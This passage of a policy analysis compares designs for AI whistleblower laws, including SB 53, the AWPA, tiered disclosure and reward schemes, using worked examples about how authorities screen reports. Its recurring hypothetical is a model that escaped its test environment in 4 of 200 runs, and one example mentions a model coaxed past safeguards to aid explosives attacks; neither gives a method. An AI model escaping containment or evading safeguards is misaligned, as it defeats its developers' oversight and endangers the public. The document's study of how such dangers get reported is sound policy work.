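A quick first review could achieve this if it kept, say, 60 of the 80 true reports and only 90 of the 320 unfounded ones, so that 40% of the remaining 150 were true. For AI reports, a reviewer could ask whether the sender names a particular model and test, whether logs should exist, and whether she saw the result herself. The evaluator's report of four escapes in 200 runs would pass easily, while a report claiming that a model must be dangerous because it answers too quickly would be screened out.

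The review also reduces the number of full investigations possible. If reading a report and asking a few questions takes a twentieth of the work of a full investigation, reviewing all 400 reports takes as much work as 20 investigations. The remaining 80 would find 32 hazards, still fewer than under the strict rule. To find 40, half of the reports the review selected would have to be true.

It would also discard some true reports, and the authority might never notice. One remedy is to investigate a small random sample of the rejected reports. If 5 of 50 turned out to be true, the authority would know that its reviewers were missing many true reports. These investigations would also make its visits harder for companies to predict, an advantage under Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument.

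Reviewing reports this way separates the decision to protect an employee from the decision to investigate her report. The Hamburg game tied the two together, and its prosecutors could respond to unfounded reports only by investigating fewer reports of every kind. A real authority can decide that a report isn't worth a full investigation and still leave the employee's protection in place. If the law instead made protection depend on the authority's decision to investigate, as one of the game's rules did, an employee could lose her job because the authority was short of staff.

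Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction*, consider a different way to stop weak reports from burying good ones. They compare agency-run programmes with *qui tam* suits like those under the False Claims Act, and argue that relying on courts can improve the quality of the information. A whistleblower who has to prepare a lawsuit has more reason to drop a weak case than one who only has to fill in a form. This approach suits fraud, where the money recovered can pay for the lawsuit, but works much less well for AI hazards, because a danger that has not yet hurt anyone produces no damages to share and a court could not hear the case before the model's release.

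Penalties for lying could discourage knowingly false reports without raising the belief standard for everyone else. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model how such penalties interact with rewards, courts' mistakes and standards of proof. An honest evaluator might fear that if her report turns out to be wrong, a court will mistakenly decide she lied. The penalty should therefore require proof that she knew the report was false, not just an investigation that found nothing.

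### Counting harm instead of hazards

So far, each hazard has counted equally, but one might be a chatbot that gives bad tax advice and another a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Suppose 5 of the 100 hazards are catastrophic and would each do 1,000 units of harm, while the other 95 would each do one unit.

If both rules bring in the same mix of hazards, giving catastrophes more weight because they do so much harm doesn't change how the rules compare. With 100 random investigations, the strict rule would find two catastrophic hazards and 38 ordinary ones, and the loose rule would find one catastrophic hazard and 19 ordinary ones, so the strict rule would still prevent twice as much harm.

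The severity of potential harms favours a lower evidence requirement only if a higher one is worse at bringing in reports of the most serious hazards. This seems likely for AI, though nobody has measured it. An ordinary fault often leaves complaints and error logs, so an employee can be fairly sure it exists. The evidence for a catastrophic fault may be a few odd test runs and an expert's judgment about something that has never happened. A rule that demands more certainty will therefore tend to exclude reports of catastrophic faults first.

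Suppose the strict rule brings in reports of only one of the five catastrophic hazards and 39 ordinary ones, while the loose rule brings in reports of four and 76. With 100 random investigations, the loose rule would find about one catastrophic hazard and 19 ordinary ones, preventing 1,019 units of harm. The strict rule would prevent 1,039, so even in this case the loose rule prevents roughly as much harm as the strict rule, but not more.

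The loose rule prevents more harm than the strict rule if investigators start with the most serious allegations. Suppose 60 of the 400 reports under the loose rule allege a catastrophe, including the four true ones. The authority checks all 60 and finds the four. It spends its other 40 investigations on the remaining 340 reports, of which 76 are true, and finds about nine ordinary hazards. In total it finds only 13 hazards, compared with 40 under the strict rule, but it prevents 4,009 units of harm, nearly four times as much.

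If 87 of its 100 investigations found nothing, the authority would have to explain to its legislature why so few reports were substantiated. Its investigators would also have to keep taking alarming reports seriously after dozens of false alarms, and the Hamburg students got worse at something similar within 30 rounds.

Employees would also learn that alleging a catastrophe gets a report read first. If exaggeration raised the number of such reports from 60 to 200, the authority could check only half of them and would find about two of the four catastrophic hazards, which is still twice as many as under the strict rule. If everyone exaggerated, the authority could learn nothing from the allegations and would again be choosing reports at random. It should therefore judge severity from the facts in a report, such as what the model did and what it could access, and give little weight to the sender's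 prediction of the harm.

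## Design options for a law covering AI lab staff

A law for AI lab staff needs a belief standard, a danger threshold and a list of recipients. Legislators have to choose them together, because a strict choice on one can undo a lenient choice on another. Most of what people have proposed or enacted for the labs comes close to one of four designs:

- A **catastrophe rule** protects a report of lawful danger only if the danger is catastrophic.
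- A **danger rule** protects anyone who reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger.
- A **good-faith rule** protects any honest safety concern.
- A **tiered rule** requires more of an employee as her audience widens.

Real bills differ in many other ways, so to isolate the thresholds, we assume that all four designs also protect reports of illegality, cover contractors and use the contributing-factor test for retaliation. We also assume that only the tiered rule ever protects someone who goes to the press.

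### The catastrophe rule

SB 53 is the model for this design. In plain words, the clause would read:

> An employer may not punish a worker for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a material risk of a catastrophe of a kind listed in this Act.

Under this rule, companies know which dangers count, and officials should receive few enough reports to treat each one as urgent. It is also politically achievable, since it is the only one of the four that a legislature has enacted specifically for AI labs. Anthropic supported SB 53 and listed its whistleblower protections among the bill's merits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing. Labour unions, the University of California and dozens of advocacy groups also backed the bill as a whole, though they may have cared little about this clause.

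Its main weakness is that it leaves out some very serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a lab whose internal tests show that a model, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, is extremely effective at helping people build conventional explosives and use them in terrorist attacks. The lab hides the results and misstates them in public. The example was a criticism of an early draft of SB 53, which set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The enacted law lowered that number to 50, but a tester who reported the danger would probably still have no protection, because conventional explosives are not on the law's list of weapons and a human would direct the attack. Reporting the lab's false statement might not protect her either, since SB 53 mainly forbids false statements about catastrophic risk as the Act defines it.

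The evaluator in the invented case would have a stronger claim to protection, because a model evading its developer's control is one of the listed ways a catastrophe could happen. But she would have to persuade a court that a chance of about 1 in 1,500 is "material", so nobody could promise her protection in advance.

### Industry's objections to SB 53

In April 2025, SB 53 contained little except whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for that month's hearing, *SB 53* (2025), records no timely opposition, and an earlier committee had passed the bill 13–0. That version set a higher casualty threshold than the final law but covered more staff, because it wasn't limited to those responsible for addressing serious safety risks.

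By September the bill also required companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group now opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. This timing suggests that the whistleblower clause was not industry's main concern, although some groups may have missed the April deadline.

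The last three groups did object to the clause in a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces. They argued that California's existing law was enough, that a special standard for one industry would cause confusion, and that employers needed a "brightline threshold". They wrote that terms like "specific and substantial danger" are inherently subjective because people in research may disagree significantly about which actions are risky.

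In part of this argument, the groups wrongly cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting people who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The Act covers fraud and breaches of securities rules, and it did not help Christian Nielsen when he complained about fire safety reviews. Their other example, section 6310 of California's Labor Code, concerns unsafe working conditions. It might help a technician who breathes toxic fumes at work, but not one who thinks a model will hurt the public.

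The groups are right that competent people disagree about AI risk. But protecting only reports of illegal conduct would replace some of that disagreement with disagreement among lawyers, because courts have barely interpreted the new AI statutes. It would also leave employees unprotected when they report a lawful danger, however obvious. A legislature that wants more certainty could instead publish examples of reports that qualify, as a Senate committee did in 1978 with its example of a nuclear engineer.

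### The danger rule

The AWPA is close to this design, which New York already applies to all industries:

> An employer may not punish a worker for telling the company or a public authority something that she reasonably believes shows that AI poses a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law.

Bullock and Arnold argue for protecting reports of dangers that break no law, because the law often lags behind technology. When the file-sharing service Napster launched in 1999, its legality was unclear. By the time courts had decided, new sites were using slightly different technology, which lower courts found legal until the Supreme Court ruled otherwise in 2005. An employee who needed a settled answer would have waited six years, but an AI model can go from training to release in months.

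The rule also uses a phrase that federal courts have interpreted for decades. Sayidali and colleagues point out that judges have not taken it to require a catastrophe. They call the standard considerably broader than SB 53's. That is true for moderate dangers but less clear for remote ones, because *Chambers* lets a court dismiss a harm as improbable.

The rule's main weakness is its treatment of highly speculative future harms. Bullock and Arnold accept that the AWPA will probably not protect reports of these harms, which are the ones some lab employees worry about most.

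The evaluator would probably be protected, because she can name the model, the fault and the release date, and a competent colleague could share her view. The company would argue that a 13.5% chance of a fault is speculation. A court that reads "substantial" sensibly should reject that argument, because a model that breaks into other people's systems in 2% of runs would be a serious problem after release.

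The AWPA has attracted unusually little open opposition. More than 20 public interest groups urged Senate leaders to pass it in June 2025. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that over thirty senators from both parties belong to a caucus on whistleblower protection. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial industry pushback by mid-2025, and they add that even the investor Martin Casado and the commentator Dean Ball, both generally sceptical of AI regulation, had reacted well to whistleblower bills such as SB 53. But the lack of industry pushback is weak evidence of consent, because companies rarely spend money fighting a bill that is stuck in committee.

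The clearest employer-side criticism comes from the law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). The firm warns clients to expect complaints about biased algorithms, safeguards that staff consider insufficient, "or other subjective concerns". It also suggests that industry groups lobby over the bill's scope, which could extend to every employer that uses AI tools.

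The objection about scope is fair, since a supermarket that schedules shifts with AI software has little to do with the problem that the 2024 signatories described. Congress could address it by limiting the danger clause to companies that develop powerful models, without changing how much evidence anyone needs. The objection about subjectivity is weaker, since a worker who merely feels that a safeguard is inadequate would fail the objective half of the test.

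### The good-faith rule

The loosest design asks only whether the employee is honest:

> An employer may not punish a worker for telling the company or a public authority about any AI safety concern she honestly holds.

An employee can apply this test without a lawyer. In a 2010 survey, three-quarters of federal employees said that doubts about proof would affect their decision to report, and this rule would give them the simplest possible answer. It would protect the evaluator as soon as she spoke, without any argument over whether 13.5% is too low or what "material" means.

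Few people have asked for a rule this broad. Lawrence Lessig wanted a good-faith standard in SB 53, but that law still required a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI suggests protecting an honest belief in a "substantial and specific" danger, as Illinois does, which would combine this rule's belief standard with the danger rule's threshold. The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill suggested that legislators might draw on "good faith" reporting in fields such as cybersecurity. A supporter of AI whistleblower legislation goes further in the National Law Review, arguing that staff need ways to report even potential violations and safety issues of every kind, and that the law should encourage and reward their complaints.

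The rule is weak because it gives employees no reason to check their concerns. Even if the evaluator could run 150 more tests overnight, the results would not affect her protection, so she might skip them if she were busy or nervous. The rule would also protect her colleague who believes every new model is dangerous and has never opened a log.

A good-faith standard would work badly with California's presumption that a punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. An employee who reported one sincere worry to her manager every quarter would be covered by the presumption for 360 days a year. A legislature that adopts a good-faith standard should therefore either omit the presumption or limit it to reports backed by some evidence.

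Critics also worry that broad laws would expose company secrets. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring an employee with access to them. The wording above avoids this by protecting only reports to the employer and to authorities. A good-faith rule that also covered reports to the press or other companies would be much harder to defend.

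### The tiered rule

The fourth design borrows from the laws of Britain, Japan and the European Union:

> An employer may not punish a worker for reporting a danger from AI
>
> (a) inside the company, if she honestly believes the danger exists;
>
> (b) to a public authority, if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific; or
>
> (c) to anyone else, if she meets the test in (b) and also reasonably believes either that serious harm is imminent or that an authority has received her report and failed to act in time.

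A tiered standard is attractive because it requires the least evidence for internal reports, where a mistake does the least harm. An employee with a half-formed worry can raise it with her manager right away and look for better evidence before taking it further.

But the rule encourages the least certain employees to report to their employer first, and the employer can then remove their access to the evidence they need for the next tier. The rule is also complicated. If the evaluator emails her manager and copies in an outside researcher, she has made two disclosures under two different tests, and may not realise it.

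She would be protected when she told her manager, and probably when she told the attorney general. If she told a newspaper before the release, she would have to show that serious harm was imminent, but by her own figures the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,500. Her case would be stronger once the model was public and the attorney general had done nothing.

American advocates disagree about the last tier, disclosure to the public. In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues recommended that Congress protect such disclosures under certain conditions, although two of them, Ganz and Koch, advised against it in their own guide the same month. Gitau and colleagues accept that this protection has no American precedent but think AI justifies it, since AI developers themselves call the technology unprecedented and high-risk. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, because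 companies could innovate freely if someone could warn the public when a danger appeared. But a warning is a poor substitute for regulation if the public cannot act on it, and newspaper readers cannot inspect a model or delay its release.

### How the four designs compare

The table applies each design to four people: the evaluator, the tester in the explosives example, the colleague who distrusts every model, and a researcher who warns in general terms, as Jacob Coxon did, that the labs are gambling with human lives.

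| Report | Catastrophe rule | Danger rule | Good-faith rule | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator to her manager | Uncertain | Probably protected | Protected | Protected |
| Evaluator to the attorney general | Uncertain | Probably protected | Protected | Probably protected |
| Evaluator to a newspaper, before release | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Doubtful |
| Tester to the attorney general, about explosives | Probably not protected | Probably protected | Protected | Probably protected |
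| Colleague to the attorney general, without reading the logs | Not protected | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Researcher to the attorney general, in general terms | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Protected | Probably not protected |

The danger rule and the tiered rule give the same results for a report to the attorney general. They differ for reports inside the company, where the tiered rule would protect even the colleague, and for reports to the press. Compared with the danger rule, the good-faith rule is certain to add only protection for people who can't point to good evidence or a specific danger. The value of that protection depends on how many of them turn out to be right, which nobody has measured.

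Moving from the catastrophe rule to the danger rule looks like a better trade-off because it protects the tester, who has strong evidence, while still excluding the colleague, who has none.

### The July 2026 amendments to the AWPA

Gitau and colleagues wrote their amendments for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They consider the AWPA's reasonable-belief standard one of its strengths and would not change it, but four of their proposals would change other thresholds.

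The most important proposed amendment to the bill would remove the words "failure to appropriately respond" and protect reports of the danger itself. Its proponents argue that the current wording requires an employee to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, a "double evidentiary burden" that no similar statute imposes. Even a cosmetic response could give the company a defence.

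With this change, the assurance from the evaluator's manager would no longer be a defence in its own right. It would still matter, because a reasonable evaluator would take it into account before deciding that the danger persisted. The belief standard already gives companies some opportunity to fix problems before officials hear about them, since an employee who knows that engineers have fixed a fault can't reasonably believe that it is still dangerous. This weakens the case for keeping the present wording to provide that opportunity.

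A second proposal would cover breaches of state AI laws and add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients. This would complicate federal law, as Gitau and colleagues admit, but it would fill a gap. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework breaches SB 53, yet neither California law protects a contractor who reports the breach, whereas the amended AWPA would.

Their third proposal is the one on public disclosure. It would protect an employee who goes public if she meets any one of three conditions:

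- She has already reported through an internal or official channel, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
- She reasonably believes that reporting through those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Classified information would not qualify. The third condition is probably too loose. Retaliation is common enough that many lab employees could say they reasonably expected it and skip the official channels. Congress could tighten the condition by requiring an employee to have a reason to distrust the authorities as well as the company, since someone who fears only her manager can still write to a regulator.

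The fourth proposal would copy California's 90-day presumption into the AWPA, which would make retaliation easier to prove without affecting which reports qualify.

### Penalties for knowingly false reports

All four designs already deny protection to liars, because each requires the employee to believe what she reports. Fisher Phillips tells employers that the AWPA would not protect "bad-faith or intentionally false disclosures". That is right about intentionally false disclosures, but right about bad-faith ones only if "bad faith" means dishonesty. An employee who reports a real danger out of spite can still reasonably believe it exists. Ganz and Koch want statutes to include an explicit rule that motive doesn't matter, because employers often point to a whistleblower's mixed motives to attack valid claims.

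A legislature could go further and fine people who lie in their reports. Lying to a federal agency about something important is already a crime, so the fine would mainly affect false reports made inside companies or to state officials. But courts could punish honest people by mistake.

Suppose 1,000 lab employees make reports and 10 of them are lying. Suppose also that 86.5% of the 990 honest reports, or about 856, are wrong, which is the evaluator's chance of being wrong after 50 clean retests. If courts caught 9 of the 10 liars but mistook 2% of the honest errors for lies, they would punish 9 liars and about 17 honest people. Nearly two-thirds of those punished would be innocent, and other employees would soon hear about it.

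Requiring clear and convincing evidence that the author knew the report was false would reduce mistaken punishments. If that cut the error rate to 0.2%, courts might catch only 6 of the liars and would still punish about 2 honest people. These figures are invented, but whenever lies are rare and honest mistakes are common, a penalty needs a very low error rate to do more good than harm.

Weak lawsuits need a separate remedy, because an employee who made an honest report can still file a baseless retaliation complaint. The federal aviation statute, from which the AWPA borrows its burden of proof, lets the Labor Department award an employer up to $1,000 in legal fees if a complaint is frivolous or brought in bad faith. Ganz and Koch would never make an employee pay the employer's fees. A small capped award seems unlikely to deter serious claims, but $1,000 won't deter many AI engineers from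 filing frivolous ones.

### An intake office with technical staff

The Institute for Law & AI recommends that any federal bill create a formal channel for reporting AI risks, such as a hotline or a designated office. Federal laws on railroads and trucking already direct agencies to create similar channels. In 2025 the Institute suggested giving this role to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then responsible for collecting information from frontier developers. In their comments to the California expert group, Bullock and Arnold argued that such an office would reassure companies that their secrets would be protected and whistleblowers that their information would be used.

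An expert office reduces the damage from unfounded reports because it can settle many of them quickly. In the evaluator's case, another 136 clean runs would bring the chance that the fault persists from 13.5% to below 1%:

0.135 × 0.98^136 ÷ (0.135 × 0.98^136 + 0.865) ≈ 0.01

An official who knew this could ask the company for 136 more runs and the logs, and might close the case before the release date. Without that knowledge, the official might open an investigation lasting months, or file the report without acting on it. California relies on its attorney general and Office of Emergency Services, and LawAI thinks both need access to specialist expertise to evaluate such reports.

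Speed matters as much as expertise. Ganz and Koch recommend deadlines like the EU's, but the evaluator might not get an answer under those deadlines until long after the release. An AI office would need a faster track for reports about an imminent release or test.

The Institute for Law & AI also suggests that making the office the only protected recipient might ease industry's worries about secrets. But if the office were understaffed, or its head were friendly with the labs, employees would have no other protected way to report. An employee who wrote to the wrong agency by mistake would also lose her protection. A safer rule would name the office as the normal recipient, protect a confidential report to any public authority, and require other agencies to forward what they receive.

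### Advice before a disclosure

Fewer unfounded reports would reach officials if employees could first ask someone who knew the answer. AIWI's Third Opinion service tries to let them do this by putting their questions to experts whom the insider and the service choose together. AIWI also refers people to specialist lawyers, some of whom work for free.

Beri and Baker propose that a government whistleblower office should advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the rules. Its advice would carry more weight than an independent adviser's, but an official who hears about a serious danger can't easily ignore it. An employee who only wanted advice might find that she had started an investigation, whereas an independent adviser would leave that decision to her.

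Advice can also be used against the person who asks for it. Suppose an expert tells the evaluator that her evidence looks weak, and she reports the danger anyway. In a later lawsuit, the company could demand the expert's reply and use it to argue that her belief was unreasonable. Careful employees who expected this would stop asking for advice. A law could let employees keep such advice confidential, as clients can with a lawyer's advice.

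Confidentiality could also be abused, since an employee could consult five experts and show the court only the advice of the one who agreed with her. A sensible compromise would let her keep all of the advice private, but require her to disclose all of it if she relies on any.

### Secure channels and trade secrets

A law that stops a company from dismissing an employee may not stop it from suing her. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. An evaluator at an AI lab may be reporting a danger that breaks no law. If the law that protects her report doesn't also grant immunity, she could keep her job and still be sued for disclosing how the lab's test environment works.

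Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for every protected disclosure. For disclosures about dangers that break no law, this immunity matters nearly as much as the belief standard. Wilson and colleagues think careful drafting can protect whistleblowers without exposing trade secrets.

The three business groups that criticised SB 53 warned that the state would need "ironclad safeguards" for the risk summaries companies sent it. An employee's report could contain equally dangerous details. California's attorney general must keep a hotline caller's identity and information confidential during the initial review. LawAI notes that SB 53 itself does not require anonymity or confidentiality for reports to the authorities.

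A law could limit the risk by splitting a disclosure into two steps, so that a false alarm would reveal almost nothing. The evaluator would first report that a model escaped its test environment in 4 of 200 runs and that the logs exist. If the office decided to investigate, it would then collect the logs and the escape method through an encrypted system or inspect them at the company.

### A broken safety promise as enough evidence

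Another device would make reasonableness easier to show. It is a derived option, built from parts of existing proposals, and none of the supporters or critics discussed above has put it forward in this form:

> A worker's belief in a danger is reasonable if documents available to her show that the developer has broken, or is about to break, a specific safeguard in its published safety framework.

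The argument for this option is that the company chose the safeguard because it thought the safeguard was needed to control a serious risk. The company is therefore in a poor position to say later that no reasonable person could see danger in dropping it.

Suppose the evaluator's employer has promised in its framework that after any containment failure, it will complete 200 clean retests before releasing the model. The log shows 50, and the release is nine days away with no more tests scheduled. She could prove her case with the framework, the log and the release plan, and a judge would not have to decide how dangerous the model is. The law would need the words "about to break" to cover her now, because the company does not break its promise until release day.

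Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy has made the nearest existing proposal, which is for the AWPA to cover failures to follow internal safety protocols. The idea is older in California, where a 2025 draft by the governor's expert group seemed to suggest protecting reports of dangerous but lawful conduct only where a company had broken its own policies. Bullock and Arnold criticised that draft because it would have encouraged labs to promise less. The final report instead gives a release that skips steps in a company's safety policy as an example of conduct that staff might deserve protection for reporting.

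Bullock and Arnold's objection has less force when a broken promise is sufficient for protection but not necessary. A second lab might promise only "appropriate testing". If protection required a broken promise, its staff would probably have none. Under the derived rule, they could still rely on the ordinary test of reasonable belief. The lab would have less incentive to be vague, but still some, because a vague promise would make its staff's cases harder to prove.

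The rule would also protect some mistaken reports, because a cautious lab may build in such wide margins that missing one safeguard creates no real danger. Limiting the rule to specific safeguards, such as a test, a security measure or a condition for release, would exclude reports about late paperwork. An official could check the alleged breach in an afternoon by comparing documents.

The rule would add little for employees of large developers in California, where breaking a published framework is already illegal and section 1102.5 protects employees who report it. It would help contractors most, along with staff in states that have no such law.

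### Rewards and the right threshold

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps 10% to 30%, as the SEC does. Whether that calls for a stricter evidence threshold depends on the size of the penalties.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a reward would be at most $100,000 to $300,000. A regulator running 50 more tests would have about a 9% chance of confirming the fault in the evaluator's case. If that fault also broke the law, her expected reward would be roughly $9,000 to $26,000. Few well-paid lab engineers would risk their jobs or invent a danger for that amount.

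If whistleblowers received a share of large penalties, an employee could profit from reporting a danger she thought almost certainly did not exist. Gitau and colleagues want companies that retaliate to pay up to 1% of worldwide revenue. If a law set penalties for safety violations on the same scale, a lab with revenue of $20 billion could owe $200 million, and a reward of 10% to 30% of that penalty could reach $20 million to $60 million. Even a 1% chance of winning the reward would be worth $200,000 to $600,000.

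An AI law could require more evidence for payment than for protection. It could follow the SEC in paying only for successful cases, while still protecting everyone with a reasonable belief. But if a legislature combined large rewards with a good-faith rule, the intake office would need many more staff, because the hope of payment would attract reports with little chance of success and the rule would protect the people who sent them.

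Rewards would also not encourage employees to report lawful dangers, because those reports lead to no penalty that a whistleblower could share. Rewards would draw employees' attention towards provable violations and away from the uncertain warnings that the danger rule is meant to protect.

Generous remedies for retaliation can have a similar effect. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a whistleblower who wins might receive her unvested shares early, an incentive they compare to the SEC's rewards. An employee who expected to be dismissed anyway could then gain millions by reporting something first. A reasonable-belief standard would stop her if she had nothing to report, but it would be much less of an obstacle if she had spent two years collecting other people's worrying test results. A court would therefore have to examine closely whether the company had decided to dismiss her before she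 made her report.
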